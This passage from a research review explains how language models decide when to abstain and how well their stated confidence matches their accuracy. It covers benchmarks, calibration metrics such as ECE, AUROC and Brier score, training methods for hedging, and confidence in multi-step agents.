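Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reached a similar result with Qwen3-14B. They trained a separate selector to judge proposed answers and compared it with a threshold on the model's own judgment. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. Training the answering model with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions. On NQ-Open, a different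 set of questions, the selector still scored below a system that always abstains.

How readily a model abstains depends heavily on its training examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 2.5% of the examples used to fine-tune four small models and rewrote only the responses. The models abstained more on questions without a known answer when the new responses were abstentions, and less when they were direct answers. Developers can therefore make a model sound more or less modest without changing how much it knows, so whether it abstains on the right questions has to be measured separately.

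### "I don't know" tokens and null fields

A program that uses a model's replies has to recognize when the model has abstained, which can be difficult. When Moon's prompts stated the rule without the extra line, the grader classified about 20% of replies as abstentions, but in more than a third of those, the model did not admit in the first sentence that it had no answer. A program that looked only for a phrase such as "I don't know" at the start would have treated those replies as answers.

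A fixed marker solves this problem. Terven and colleagues told their model to reply with exactly "IDK" when it abstained. A developer can go further and add a token to the model's vocabulary that means only "I don't know", much as Codd's null marks only a missing value. Training can then shift probability toward this token when the model would otherwise give a wrong answer.

Structured output, in which a model fills in a form with named fields for another program to read, contains actual nulls. A model that extracts allergy records from a letter might return:

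```
{ "patient": "Ben", "date": "May 3", "substance": null }
```

The form has to let the model leave a field empty. If the developer requires text in the "substance" field and the software blocks any output that doesn't fit, the model will have to write "penicillin", or perhaps "unknown", which another program may then store as the name of a drug.

A null in a form can also be as ambiguous as one in SQL. It may mean that the letter doesn't name the substance, that the field doesn't apply, or that the name is illegible. A second field that gives the reason, with codes like those in HL7's standard, lets the model separate these cases. If the program saves the record in a database, queries that contain "not" can go wrong in the ways described earlier.

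But a clerk normally enters a null after noticing that the value is missing, while a model predicts "null" the same way it predicts "penicillin". The model can leave a field empty when the letter names the drug, or invent a drug when the letter doesn't name one. Adding the option can also change how often a model abstains, as Moon found with "I abstain" and Ling and colleagues found with "Unknown". A developer who allows nulls therefore needs to check both the filled and the empty fields against the original letters.

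### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 and reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In October 2026, the firm released a version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

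The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and abstains on five has a rate of 50%. One that answers 20 correctly, gets eight wrong and abstains on 72 has a rate of only 10%, even though it makes more errors.

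Results from the earlier version of the test show how far apart the two measures can be. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a main score of 43. Those two figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly, or roughly 73% of those it did not get right.

A high hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model guessed when it should have abstained. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, gives them all, and gets 60 right. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstained on the 40 it got wrong. But if a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention scores zero, the model was right to answer every question, because it scored 20 and would have scored 0 by abstaining on them all. To tell whether a model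 guesses too much, a tester needs to know how likely its answers were to be right and how bad a mistake would be.

The questions in AA-Omniscience have answers on record somewhere. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that nobody could answer as asked, because they concern an unknown future, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary details. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of this and similar tests, even frontier models did not abstain reliably, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem. Those results are mostly from 2025 models. The AA-Omniscience rates can't show whether newer models handle such questions better, because a model can decline to name an obscure date and still accept a question's false premise.

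## Does a stated confidence carry information?

Anyone deciding whether to act on a model's answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the model. MYCIN's builders similarly asked specialists to put a number on their confidence in each rule. A language model will nearly always supply a number, but the number is only worth reporting if high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. Ideally, answers given 90% confidence should also be right about nine times in ten.

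### What "90%" and MYCIN's 0.9 measure

MYCIN's certainty factor measured how far evidence shifted belief in a hypothesis, but a user who reads "I'm 90% confident" takes the number as the probability that the answer is right.

Outcomes can show that a stated probability is wrong. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and only 60 are right, it is overconfident. A certainty factor doesn't predict how often a conclusion will be right. Ben's certainty factor of 0.74 for streptococcus could correspond to a probability of 80% or 4%, depending on how common the infection is, so outcomes alone can't refute it.

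### Ten answers, two kinds of failure

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets five right:

| | Confidence in the 5 right answers | Confidence in the 5 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.45 | 1 |

The fourth column is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten points wide, and averages the gaps:

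```
ECE = sum over groups of
      (share of all answers in the group)
      × |share right in the group − average confidence in the group|
```

All of model A's answers fall into one group, where half are right and the confidence is 50%, so the error is 0. Model B's answers fall into two groups. Those at 95% are all right, a gap of 0.05, and those at 85% are all wrong, a gap of 0.85, so the average error is 0.45. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with ties counting as half.

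Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a user choose which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a user could separate its right answers from its wrong ones by rejecting everything below 90%. *CALIBER* (2026) gives this as the reason for reporting both measures. Model B is also easier to fix. A developer could grade a sample of its answers, then replace 95% with 100% and 85% with 0%. This wouldn't work for model A, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number.

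Some researchers instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Because the score combines both properties, it may not show which one is missing. For example, model A scores better (0.25) than model B (0.36), although B's stated confidences are more useful once converted.

### Small models that are almost always certain

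Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that the models would state 95% or more on over 60% of their answers. They did so on 91.7%, although most models' accuracy was between 59% and 76%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers.

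AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the stated confidences carried a little information, but it came from the few answers with confidence below the ceiling. A program that accepted every answer with a stated confidence of at least 95% would have accepted about nine in ten answers.

The test used one short prompt, and the software always picked the most probable token, so other prompts might do better, although one alternative did much worse. When Cacioli asked the models to choose among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five models' accuracy fell below 5%, apparently because the prompt kept them from answering the question at all.

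In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state more informative confidence levels. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while a probe reading its internal activity reached 0.84, so the activity held more information than the model's stated confidence conveyed. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Its target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

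Under the registered plan, training used only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Nearly all the confidence targets were therefore close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.51 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, and the plan required stopping there.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The trained model used practically only two numbers:

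| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77% |
| 5% | 494 | 22% |

This is a milder version of model B. The stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but each is off by more than 17 points. A user who knew this could read "95%" as 77%. Accuracy still dropped from 57% to 50%. The successful version was not part of the registered plan, so someone needs to repeat it.

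The paper describes its targets as self-consistency, which normally means agreement among repeated answers. But its targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key. If they had measured only agreement, any question that the model got wrong in the same way ten times would have had a target of 95%.

### Fifteen larger models and one human

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues report much better results for larger models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. The questions were divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, particular words from well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Each model answered the whole set three times. A volunteer with internet access also answered the whole set, with one minute per question.

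| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing among four options and stating 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions. A constant confidence of 82.7% would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored 0.143. Gemini's actual score was lower, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. The volunteer was right on 70.5%, and a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's stated confidences therefore improved on a constant by more than Gemini's did.

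Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the guesser who always states 25%. Within each family, the larger model of a generation scored better, which fits Cacioli's poor results for small models.

The mix of questions probably makes the good models look better than they are. The wording of a question about a kiosk in Madrid makes it clear that the model can't know the answer, so stating 25% is easy. It is harder for a model to doubt a plausible but false memory, which is what users usually need it to do. A comparison with one volunteer is also weak evidence about people in general.

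### Confidence that affects what a model does

A stated confidence could be a learned phrase with no connection to anything else the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such a connection in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The models answered 1,000 four-choice factual questions, then answered them again with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the option chosen in the first round. This predicted abstention in the second round much better than the difficulty of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

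Next they changed Gemma's confidence directly. They compared the model's internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it responded to 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of these. It abstained on 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence and on 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence.

The researchers found something that controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. To choose the 50 questions, they ranked questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added partly represents abstaining itself. The accuracy figures are another reason for doubt. When the share of questions Gemma answered fell from 93% to a third, its accuracy on those it answered rose from 54% to 59%. If adding the difference had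 made Gemma withhold its least reliable answers, accuracy should have risen further.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted whether the answer was right less well than the token probabilities did. Even so, in all four models the ratings helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for the token probabilities.

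### "Probably", "I think" and other hedges

Most users never ask for a number and have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Words for confidence are imprecise even between people. Studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that people use "possible", and understand it, to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sounded and trained a small program to rate new ones. They used it to compare hedges with stated numbers on SimpleQA's factual questions. These are some of the AUROC values, with an abstention counting as zero confidence:

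| Model | Hedges, ordinary prompt | Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording did not indicate whether it was right. A single instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges quite informative and cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, while its stated confidence numbers were useless. GPT-5's numbers were much better than its words. We therefore can't assume that a result for one format holds for another, even within the same model.

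The role a model is asked to play also affects its calibration. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation, and calibration varied drastically between roles.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used very short stories to compare three answer formats in Qwen3-4B. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should reply that it might be. On stories that leave the answer open like this, the model wrongly sounded certain 14% of the time when it answered in its own words, 27% when the prompt offered "I don't know", and 80% when the prompt asked for a confidence from 1 to 5.

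The last figure may overstate the problem. The researchers counted only scores below 5 as uncertain, but they had asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer. A score of 5 could reasonably have meant high confidence that the story left the matter open.

Developers can train a model to use hedges that match how consistently it answers a question. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, had models answer each training question ten times. They added a hedge to each answer according to how many of the others did not contradict it, for example "likely" for 55% to 70%, and then trained the models on the results. They measured the match on a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency and 1 is a perfect match. OLMo 2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when a prompt only asked it to express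 uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The gain also held on two sets of questions not used in training.

The trained model sometimes words its best guess oddly, as in "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," but this at least warns the user. The more serious limit is that a model can be consistently wrong, and this training teaches it to call such answers certain.

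Training a model to reason at length can weaken the match between how confident it sounds and how confident it is internally. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions trained on long worked solutions. The trained versions wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, but they were no less confident internally. On graduate-level questions, a rating of how decisive Llama 3.1 8B sounded fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Qwen2.5 7B changed in a similar way.

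We should expect some mismatch, since a phrase like "wait, let me check that" in the middle of the working isn't a claim about the final answer. It is also unclear which measure of confidence the words should match. Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways, and the estimates often disagreed about the same text. Across whole responses, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated sampling.

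### Two steps at 80%

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, raise a further difficulty. Suppose a program reads scanned letters to find which drug caused a reaction, then looks up the drug's class. It reports 80% confidence for each step, and both numbers are perfectly calibrated. In 100 letters, each step is right 80 times, but that leaves several possibilities for how often both are right:

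| How the errors fall | Both right | Only one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| On the same letters | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Never on the same letter | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Multiplying the two numbers gives 64%, which is correct only in the first row. In general, if the steps have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are right can be as high as the smaller of the two and as low as p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. MYCIN's rule for "and", which takes the smallest number, gives the top of this range. With two steps at 50%, the product is 25%, but the true probability can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. With ten steps at 90%, the product is 35% and the range is 0 to 90%.

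The numbers on the individual steps aren't enough to settle this, for the same reason that SQL can't distinguish "x = 5 or x is not 5" from a statement about two separate blanks. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that the first step is right by the probability that the second is right *given that the first is*. When an agent reports 80% for the lookup, it may be assuming that the drug's name is right, in which case the product is correct. Or it may already be allowing for a misread letter, in which case the product generally counts the same doubt twice.

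Some researchers avoid the calculation by estimating the chance that the whole task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent reports this estimate at every step, given everything so far. The paper argues that the final result is easy to label, whereas a single step often can't be clearly called right or wrong because many tasks have several good routes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate program on completed runs to estimate the probability of success from the model's token probabilities. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) does this for coding agents, using their internal activity instead.

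### Tests on agents

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were linked, so multiplying the confidence stated at each step would not have given a reliable figure for the whole task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs hid some overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A developer who checks calibration on short tasks could therefore miss it.

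Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though both companies have since released newer ones. The 41 questions were about invented financial documents and required two to five linked lookups. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a full folder that also contained irrelevant ones. With the full folder, stated confidence compared with accuracy as follows:

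| Stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 81 answers, 89% right | 118 answers, 81% right |
| 80–89 | 26 answers, 65% right | 3 answers, 33% right |
| 60–79 | 5 answers, all right | 2 answers, none right |
| Below 60 | 6 answers, 17% right | none |

In the top row, Fable's average confidence was 93.5, less than five points above its accuracy, and its lower-confidence answers were mostly less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's average was 98.4, about 17 points above its accuracy, and it rarely stated much lower numbers. With only the relevant documents, its confidence barely changed with the number of lookups. It stated at least 90 on all 123 answers, although its accuracy fell from 100% on questions with two lookups to 67% on those with five.

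The exact gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some right answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Across all six models in the study, 72% of the answers graded wrong came with a confidence of at least 80, but that share fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading.

Asking a second model for confirmation raises the problem of dependence again. In Sánchez's test, the six models, each from a different company, tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 with the provisional one. So if two models both report 90% for the same answer, the second adds less reassurance than an independent source would.
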